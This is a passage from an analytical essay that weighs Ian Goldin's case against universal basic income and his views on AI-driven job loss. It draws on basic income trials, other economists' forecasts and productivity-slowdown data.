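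Acemoglu made a political version of the argument, saying that a UBI would leave people "at home, distracted, and otherwise pacified" when democracy needs them to be active. Robeyns answered that UBI advocates assume the opposite and that nobody can predict which is right. She also doubted that having a job is good in itself, since that depends on the job.

The fourth objection is about incentives. Goldin feared that a UBI would guarantee "a lifetime of dependence", and he wanted stronger safety nets that would serve as "a lifeline towards meaningful work". Advocates reply that existing benefits already discourage work because governments withdraw them as people earn more, whereas people would keep a UBI however much they earned.

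Finland was just over halfway through a test of this when Goldin wrote. According to the Ministry of Social Affairs and Health's *Results of the basic income experiment* (2020), the government randomly chose 2,000 unemployed people and paid them €560 a month, tax-free, throughout 2017 and 2018. They did not have to look for work and kept the money if they found it. The control group was other people on the same kinds of unemployment benefit.

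The payment was about the size of the benefit it replaced, so it left people without work no richer than before but let them keep more of their pay if they took a job. Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen (2021) calculated in *Removing Welfare Traps* that someone in the control group who took a job at €2,000 a month would lose an average of 65.5% of the wage to taxes and withdrawn benefits, compared with 42.5% for a basic income recipient.

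The effect on employment was small. In the first year recipients worked 1.5 days more than the control group, which averaged 49 days, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the second year the gap was 6.6 days, but a 2018 reform had tightened the conditions for unemployment benefits and affected the two groups differently, so the researchers couldn't isolate the effect of the basic income. Goldin's objection implies that recipients would withdraw from working life when the obligations ended, but they didn't. They also kept using employment services at a high rate, which Verho and colleagues attribute mainly to the supplements paid to people on training and work programmes.

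Recipients also reported less depression and loneliness, and more trust in other people and in institutions, than the control group. This is weak evidence against Goldin's fears about cohesion, because only 31% of recipients and 20% of the control group answered the survey, and the researchers said they couldn't be certain that the basic income caused the difference.

The Finnish trial left out people with jobs, who might work less if they received extra money. An American trial included some of them. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) studied 1,000 people on low incomes who received $1,000 a month for three years, and 2,000 others who received $50 a month. According to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*, OpenAI supplied $24 million of the almost $40 million in payments. Its head, Sam Altman, has often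 said that AI may make some form of basic income necessary.

The larger payment reduced labour market participation by 3.9 percentage points, and recipients worked one to two hours less a week. Their partners cut their hours by a similar amount. Each dollar of cash lowered the household's other income by about 29 cents. Recipients spent the extra time mostly on leisure, and an early improvement in their wellbeing disappeared after the first year.

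Results elsewhere vary widely. *Basic Income and Labor Supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) found that giving people in Germany €1,200 a month for three years had no effect on their employment and slightly increased training or education. But only 122 people received the money, according to DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project*, so the study could easily have missed a fall like the American one. Kenworthy cites a Spanish trial among low-income households in which employment fell by 20 percentage points after two years, and a Canadian town where labour market participation fell by about 10 points in the 1970s.

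Goldin therefore has some support for saying that unconditional cash reduces work, but much less for "a lifetime of dependence", since most of the American recipients kept working. None of these trials lasted a lifetime, though, and none made recipients pay the taxes that a national UBI would require.

### Whether a UBI would postpone the debate

Goldin's last objection is that a UBI would offer leaders "a panacea" and delay a discussion about jobs. Van Parijs sees a UBI as a way to bring about some of the changes Goldin wants discussed. He argues that people with a guaranteed income could more easily cut their hours, retrain or take a break between jobs, and would accept only work they found attractive. Robeyns likewise thinks that workers who can afford to quit have more power over their employers.

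The American trial gives little support to the idea that cash leads to better jobs. Vivalt and colleagues found no improvement in job quality and could rule out even small improvements. But the trial gave extra money to only a thousand people, so employers had no reason to improve conditions for everyone. They might have to if every worker had more money. Kenworthy partly agrees with Goldin and suggests that a UBI might reduce public pressure on governments to provide jobs.

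### If there isn't enough work

A safety net that leads back to work is only useful if there are enough jobs. If old jobs are disappearing faster than new ones appear, as Goldin claimed in 2018, retraining and help with relocating can change who gets the remaining jobs, but some people will still be out of work.

Goldin wants to change how societies share and reward work. He called for shorter weeks, more part-time work, and rewards for care, home work and the creative industries. Suppose 100 people each work 40 hours a week, and machines replace a fifth of those hours. The remaining 3,200 hours could provide 80 full-time jobs or 100 jobs of 32 hours. Sharing the hours equally keeps everyone employed, but weekly pay falls by 20% unless hourly pay rises by 25%. Goldin didn't say who would cover the difference. The example also works only if people can do one another's jobs, which is doubtful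 if, as he argues, the remaining work needs different skills and is in different cities.

Germany has used a version of this policy. Under *Kurzarbeit*, firms cut hours instead of staff and the state replaces part of the lost pay. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* credits it with helping Germany become the only G7 country to avoid rising unemployment in the 2008 crisis. But those firms expected demand to recover. If the work has been permanently automated, the state would have to keep paying indefinitely.

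Rewards for care raise a different problem, because a state that pays people to look after relatives at home is giving them an income without a job, which is close to what Goldin objects to. The economist Tony Atkinson proposed something similar, a "participation income" for people who work, look for work or do other socially useful things. Browne and Immervoll note that mild conditions on such an income would save little money, while strict ones would make it hard to distinguish from ordinary benefits. Goldin could reasonably answer that his version rewards a contribution, but he doesn't say who would decide what counts as one.

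In the American trial, a plain cash payment shortened the working week a little. But it did not lead people to do more of the activities Goldin wants to reward, since Vivalt and colleagues could rule out even small increases in time spent on childcare.

Kenworthy opposes a UBI for now, partly because existing welfare states have a good record and nobody knows a UBI's long-term effects. He says it would become "a necessity" if robots could do complex personal work, such as teaching preschool children or caring for the elderly, as well as people do, and few paid jobs remained. Browne and Immervoll also allow that a basic income might be an effective way to compensate people if technology caused very widespread losses. Tying the policy to the amount of work left seems more consistent than Goldin's position. Goldin predicted large-scale displacement but named no level at which he would accept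 a UBI.

### Goldin's own proposals

In 2018 Goldin wanted governments to help people find work, retrain and move to other cities. He gave no benefit rates, time limits or budget. The mobility vouchers he later supported with Lee-Devlin are more specific, but they would help only with moving.

AI Frontiers points out that it is unclear which industries workers should retrain for. The same article reports better evidence for wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take a worse-paid one. An American programme raised the probability of employment by an estimated 8% to 17% and largely paid for itself. Goldin didn't mention wage insurance in 2018, but it would suit his aims, especially by helping people such as call-centre workers who move to lower-paid jobs.

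In a University of Oxford recording of the May 2021 launch of his book *Rescue*, Goldin argues that spending on education, health and clean energy improves people's skills and makes the economy grow faster, so how governments spend matters more than how much. He also complains that Britain applauded its essential workers and then offered them a "puny" 1% pay rise. This gives some idea of what he means by rewarding care, though he didn't propose a different figure. His website lists two talks from 2025, "Education and skills in a time of AI" and "The jobs and skills of the future", but no text of either was found.

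His most specific proposals are on tax. The Conversation's *Book calls for a rethink of capitalism amid the ravages of COVID-19* lists four from *Rescue*: closing tax havens and loopholes, taxing the wealth of the top 1%, raising inheritance taxes on the same group, and setting an income tax that exempts the lowest earners and rises steeply for the highest. The review gives no rates. At the book's launch, Goldin cited post-war taxes of 70% to show that conservative governments had once accepted high taxes, but he did not propose that rate himself.

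Some of his other remarks identify problems without proposing remedies. In 2019 he warned that digital business was eroding tax revenue in poor countries, but didn't propose a tax to recover it. In *Rescue* he blames rising inequality partly on attacks on trade unions and weaker competition policy. The reviewer thought Goldin still gave too little attention to concentrated economic power, which taxes on the rich reduce only indirectly.

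The 2021 proposals also weaken his first objection to a UBI. In 2018 he rejected it partly because it would require much higher taxes and cause deficits to balloon, but in 2021 he recommended higher taxes on the rich and defended very large public debts. He could still say that education is an investment and a UBI is not, but that argument is about how best to use the money, not whether a country can afford a UBI. His case for borrowing depended on interest rates staying very low, and they rose sharply in 2022.

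In 2021 he called for richer countries to write off the debts of low-income countries whose governments would spend the money well. He presented this as a response to the pandemic, and didn't say how much debt relief it would take to replace the growth these countries might lose to automation.

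## How his position compares with those of other economists

Most economists who write about AI share Goldin's concern for displaced workers. They disagree about how many workers will be displaced, whether new work will absorb them, and whether governments should try to change the technology itself, which Goldin does not propose.

### How much work AI will take over

AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) collects forecasts that AI will add anywhere from 0.1% to 30% to annual growth over the next decade.

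Daron Acemoglu's forecast is among the more cautious. In July 2026 he published the essay *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*, which the Chinese outlet Huxiu (2026) ran in translation. He expects AI to take over less than 5% of work completely in the next ten years, because whole jobs require more reliability and versatility than it has, and because firms must reorganise before they can use it. His example is the speech recognition program Dragon NaturallySpeaking, which was 95% accurate in 1997 but brought consumers little benefit for two decades because of company takeovers, a badly chosen market and compatibility problems.

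Acemoglu's 5% is a forecast of replacement, while Goldin's 47% counts jobs that machines could technically do, so both numbers could be right. Acemoglu disputes Goldin's further forecast that those jobs will be lost. AI agents' rapid progress on the Remote Labor Index makes Acemoglu's point about reliability look weaker. His point about slow adoption has held up better, since total headcounts have barely changed.

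Carl Benedikt Frey, who co-wrote the 47% estimate, now stresses how little employers may gain from AI. In *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, Frey (2026) describes a "verification tax". When someone is accountable for the result, AI produces only a draft, so the gain is the time saved in writing it minus the time spent checking it. He cites a large study of customer support, where an AI assistant raised productivity by about 14%, and a trial in which experienced programmers took about 19% longer with AI tools. That trial used tools from early 2025, so its result is weak evidence about current models. Frey's stronger example is the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, which filed a court motion containing invented citations that only the opposing lawyers noticed. In a November 2026 MoneyWeek interview, *Carl Benedikt Frey* (Partridge, 2026), he was still warning investors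 not to expect miracles from AI.

Frey's argument fits Goldin's focus on call centres and standard paperwork, where mistakes do little harm and are easy to spot. It also suggests a danger Goldin hasn't stressed. If law firms stop hiring juniors, in ten years they may have nobody able to check the AI's work.

Daniel Susskind, a professor at Gresham College in London, takes the possibility of large job losses more seriously than Goldin does. In *A World Without Work*, Susskind (2026) argues that machines replace people at some tasks and raise demand for their work at others. He says earlier generations worried too much because they underestimated this extra demand. He thinks this could change as machines learn more tasks, because they could also do the additional work that growth creates. He calls this outcome possible but not inevitable.

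Joshua Gans of the University of Toronto, usually an optimist, has described a harm that could come before any job losses. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Takes the Meaning First* (2026), he argued in a July 2026 working paper that when a firm publicly shows that a machine can do a task, people value the human version less, even if the worker keeps the job and the salary. Goldin's case against a UBI relies on the meaning people get from work. If Gans is right, keeping people employed protects less of that meaning than Goldin assumes.

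### Whether displaced people will find other work

David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, agrees with Goldin that people who lose their jobs to technology usually don't get the new jobs it creates. In Issues in Science and Technology's *How Is AI Shaping the Future of Work?*, he said this is true even if technology creates as many jobs as it destroys. Few lawyers retrain as computer scientists, so occupations tend to change from one generation to the next.

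But Autor doesn't expect a shortage of jobs. He says the United States is running out of workers. He worries that people's expertise will lose its value. Taxi drivers used to earn money from knowing the streets, and now anyone with a phone has that knowledge. Displaced workers can usually find other work, such as cleaning or security, but it pays worse because most adults can learn it quickly. Many of the former call-centre workers in Revelio Labs' data fit this description.

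Susskind distinguishes two kinds of technological unemployment. In the "frictional" kind, there are enough jobs, but people can't take them because they have the wrong skills, live in the wrong place or don't see themselves doing that kind of work. In the "structural" kind, there isn't enough work. Autor fears the frictional kind. Goldin described the structural kind in 2018 and the frictional kind in 2021.

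Goldin puts much more weight on place than Susskind does, and Autor's research on trade with China supports Goldin. Chinese competition eliminated more than a million American manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007. That is a small number for the whole country, but the losses were concentrated in relatively few counties, mostly in the South, where they wiped out the main industry and did lasting damage.

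Autor nevertheless expects AI to be different, because it will affect particular occupations more than entire industries. The United States has lost millions of clerical jobs over recent decades without any region collapsing. He says this is because "there was never a clerical capital". His argument is a serious objection to Goldin's claim that AI will widen the gap between thriving cities and declining towns.

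The objection is much weaker internationally, because some countries do specialise in clerical work. If AI took over the work of contact centres in the Philippines, the losses would be as concentrated as those in the American South. Goldin's emphasis on place therefore seems better suited to comparing countries than to comparing regions within a rich one.

Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz come closest to him on this point. In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021), they warn that AI could reverse half a century of gains that developing countries made by joining the world economy. Like Goldin, they fear that machines will make cheap labour less valuable and that a few firms in rich countries will collect most of the profits. They add that new technology may also require fewer natural resources, which would hurt countries that depend on exporting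 minerals or fuel. This could do serious harm to an African copper exporter, even one with too few factories to lose much from Goldin's main mechanism.

Korinek and Stiglitz also go further on remedies. They call for changes to international economic rules so that poor countries receive a larger share of the gains, whereas Goldin's main international proposal was debt relief. Goldin's contribution is to apply the same idea, that new jobs appear out of reach of the people who need them, to both a former factory town in England and a country that never had factories.

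### Whether governments should steer the technology

In February 2026 Acemoglu, Autor and Simon Johnson published a paper arguing that governments should promote "pro-worker" AI. They mean tools that make people's skills more valuable by letting people do more, as Conversable Economist's *Can AI Tools Be Pro-Worker?* (2026) explains. Acemoglu's example is software that predicts which pupils will struggle, so teachers can help them sooner. Autor would start with health care, where better tools could let nurses and X-ray technicians do more advanced work. At least half of American health spending is public money, so the government has a lot of influence over how hospitals use AI.

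Acemoglu also wants governments to tax labour and capital at the same rate, subsidise demonstration projects, tax digital advertising and build a market for high-quality data. Taxing labour more heavily than capital encourages firms to automate. Suppose a worker costs a firm €100 plus €25 in tax, while a machine for the same job costs €110 plus €5. The firm buys the machine, although it costs more before tax. If the tax rates were equal, the firm would keep the worker. Goldin's tax proposals don't address this incentive.

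In *WTF is pro-worker AI?*, Gans objects that nobody can tell in advance which tools are pro-worker. Expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, so a tool that lets nurses do some of a doctor's work may raise nurses' pay and lower doctors' pay. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson accept that such tools have mixed effects. Gans replies that universal education, which nobody calls bad for workers, also made literate people less scarce.

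He also says they fail to identify a market failure. With fossil fuels, economists could point to pollution that nobody paid for. This criticism seems only partly fair, because a tax system that favours machines would bias firms towards automation, which is the kind of cause he asks for. His own working paper describes another when it calls the lost sense of meaning an "externality", a harm to people who had no say in the decision.

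Gans would instead let people experiment and deal with problems as they appear. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026), a debate from October 2026, Acemoglu wanted to keep AI within safe uses. Gans answered that this would stop most people from discovering what AI is good for, and that societies can manage its distortions as they have learned to manage people's. The debate was about AI that misbehaves, but the same choice arises with jobs. Autor's evidence from the American South is a reason to doubt that Gans's approach would work there, because the damage in the South lasted long after the factories closed.

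Autor therefore wants to protect workers as well as steer technology, and he favours wage insurance. Under the American scheme he describes, someone who lost a $25-an-hour job and took one at $15 received half the difference, up to $5,000 over two years. At 40 hours a week, that worker would reach the limit in about six months. But the payments would not make up for a permanent fall in the value of someone's skills.

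Susskind looks further ahead, to a society with too little work for everyone. It would have to find new ways to share income, let people contribute, give them a sense of purpose and limit the power of large technology companies. He is still optimistic, arguing in his 2020 book, also called *A World Without Work*, that sharing out great wealth is a better problem than having too little. This is less comforting for Kenya than for Britain, because most of the machines' owners would live outside Kenya.

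### Goldin's Renaissance comparison

Goldin is an optimist too, but he bases his optimism on history. In *Age of Discovery* (2016), he and Chris Kutarna, a political scientist, compared the present with the Renaissance. They likened the internet to Gutenberg's printing press, and the opening of the world economy after the Cold War to the voyages of Columbus and Vasco da Gama. They argued that in both periods more people exchanged more ideas, which produced a burst of discovery.

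The Renaissance voyages that spread goods and knowledge also spread disease, and in Florence the friar Girolamo Savonarola won a following among people who resented the new wealth and had them burn books and art. Goldin and Kutarna took Savonarola's rise as a warning that people who feel left behind can turn against progress. Goldin therefore wants governments to help displaced workers, partly so that discoveries can continue.

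Goldin's comparison with the Renaissance is less encouraging about jobs and wages. Wages fell behind food prices in much of Europe during the sixteenth century, so labourers could fare badly even in a great age of discovery. Goldin also uses history selectively, taking hope from the Renaissance but little reassurance from the industrial revolutions.

### The productivity slowdown

Goldin's own research shows that labour productivity growth slowed, although it should be fast if this is another age of discovery. *Why Is Productivity Slowing Down?* (Goldin, Koutroumpis and colleagues, 2024), published in the Journal of Economic Literature, compares the decade to 2005 with 2006 to 2017 in five rich countries. The Japanese figures end in 2015 and the American ones start in 1998.

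| Country | Annual growth to 2005 | Annual growth from 2006 | Slowdown, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1.65% | 0.66% | 0.99 |
| Germany | 1.85% | 0.91% | 0.94 |
| Japan | 1.68% | 0.85% | 0.82 |
| United Kingdom | 2.21% | 0.45% | 1.75 |
| United States | 2.62% | 1.00% | 1.61 |

Had the earlier trend continued, American output per person in 2017 would have been $12,610 higher, and British output £6,443 higher.

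Goldin and colleagues looked for causes that were large enough, began early enough and affected many countries. The 2008 financial crisis can't be the whole explanation, because American productivity growth had already slowed by about 2005. For the United States they arrived at these estimates:

| Cause | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Slower growth in capital per worker | 0.70 |
| Less movement of resources to the most productive firms | 0.38 |
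| Fewer benefits spreading from investment in software, research and other intangibles | 0.28 |
| Growing errors in measurement | 0.21 |
| Slower growth in trade | 0.13 |

Including a tiny offsetting effect from workers' skills, these add up to about 1.7 points, slightly more than the slowdown. The close match is partly luck, since their plausible ranges run from 15% to 195% of the American slowdown, and the same approach explains only about half of the French slowdown and more than twice the Japanese one. The estimate for trade also suggests that rich countries could lose productivity if reshoring brings production back and trade weakens further.

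### Can displacement be fast when productivity growth is slow?

To see how much output per hour should rise when machines replace many workers, suppose 100 people each produce one unit, and over 20 years machines take over the work of 47 of them.

| What happens to the 47 people | Total output | People working | Productivity growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| They find no other work | 100 | 53 | 3.2% a year |
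| They find jobs producing one unit each | 147 | 100 | 1.9% a year |
| They find jobs producing half a unit each | 123.5 | 100 | 1.1% a year |

This growth would add to any growth from other sources. Slow productivity growth is therefore compatible with rapid displacement if the displaced people end up in much less productive jobs, which is close to what Goldin and Autor fear.

The evidence up to 2017 doesn't show it happening on a large scale, though. Goldin and colleagues found that shifts of workers and spending between industries accounted for 43% of the slowdown in Germany and 12% in France, but almost none of it elsewhere. Their test would miss people who moved to worse jobs within the same industry.

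In 2018 Goldin wrote that machines were already removing jobs faster than new ones appeared, but the figures on capital that he and his co-authors report are hard to reconcile with this. Firms that replace people with machines end up with more equipment and software per worker. In the United States, growth in capital per worker added 1.09 percentage points a year to productivity growth before 2005 and 0.38 points afterwards, and its contribution also fell in the other four countries they studied.

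Faulty measurement could hide some of the gains. Statisticians calculate real output by adjusting spending for price changes, so if they miss an improvement in quality, they overstate inflation and understate growth. Around 2000, official figures overstated annual price growth for internet access, mobile phones and similar services by 12.9 percentage points. These services made up 0.99% of the American economy, so the error lowered measured growth by about 0.13 points. Around 2010, the error was 19.4 points and the services made up 1.57% of the economy, which lowered measured growth by 0.30 points. This increase of almost 0.18 points accounts for most of the effect of mismeasurement, which in total explains only 13% of the slowdown.

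The other possible answer is that the gains are delayed. Electric motors took about four decades to displace steam, because old steam equipment was still worth using and factories had to reorganise completely before they benefited from electricity. Goldin and colleagues think something similar could be happening with digital technology. But when they looked for the usual signs of such a transition, including more new firms and success for young companies, they mostly found the opposite. They concluded that the optimists had not shown that the gains would arrive later.

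A firm that hasn't yet reorganised around its machines hasn't replaced many people with them either, so a delay in reorganising would also postpone job losses. This explanation fits Goldin's long-range forecast, but not his 2018 claim that losses were already under way.

Massive displacement of workers would probably show clearly in the growth figures. *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026), an article from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, describes three scenarios from Anthropic. In the most extreme, unemployment is 12% overall and 18% among people who do cognitive work, but the economy also grows by 15.4% a year.

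Recent American growth has been much more ordinary. Productivity rose by 2.1% in 2025, and by 2.5% between the last quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025, according to official figures in Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*. That is about twice the average for 2006 to 2017, although the two sources define the economy slightly differently. Frey prefers a measure from the San Francisco Federal Reserve that removes the effect of working people and machines harder, which rose by only 0.2%. He calls it labour productivity, but the bank publishes it with its data on total factor productivity, which also subtracts the contribution of extra capital. If Frey's figure is total factor productivity, the gap between it and the official figures may partly reflect heavy investment in equipment, including data centres.

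In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate of average labor productivity growth since late 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% a year, because it found that Americans had produced the same output in 2024 and 2025 in fewer hours than it had thought. Displacement would produce that pattern, but so would an ordinary slowdown in hiring that left existing staff with more to do.
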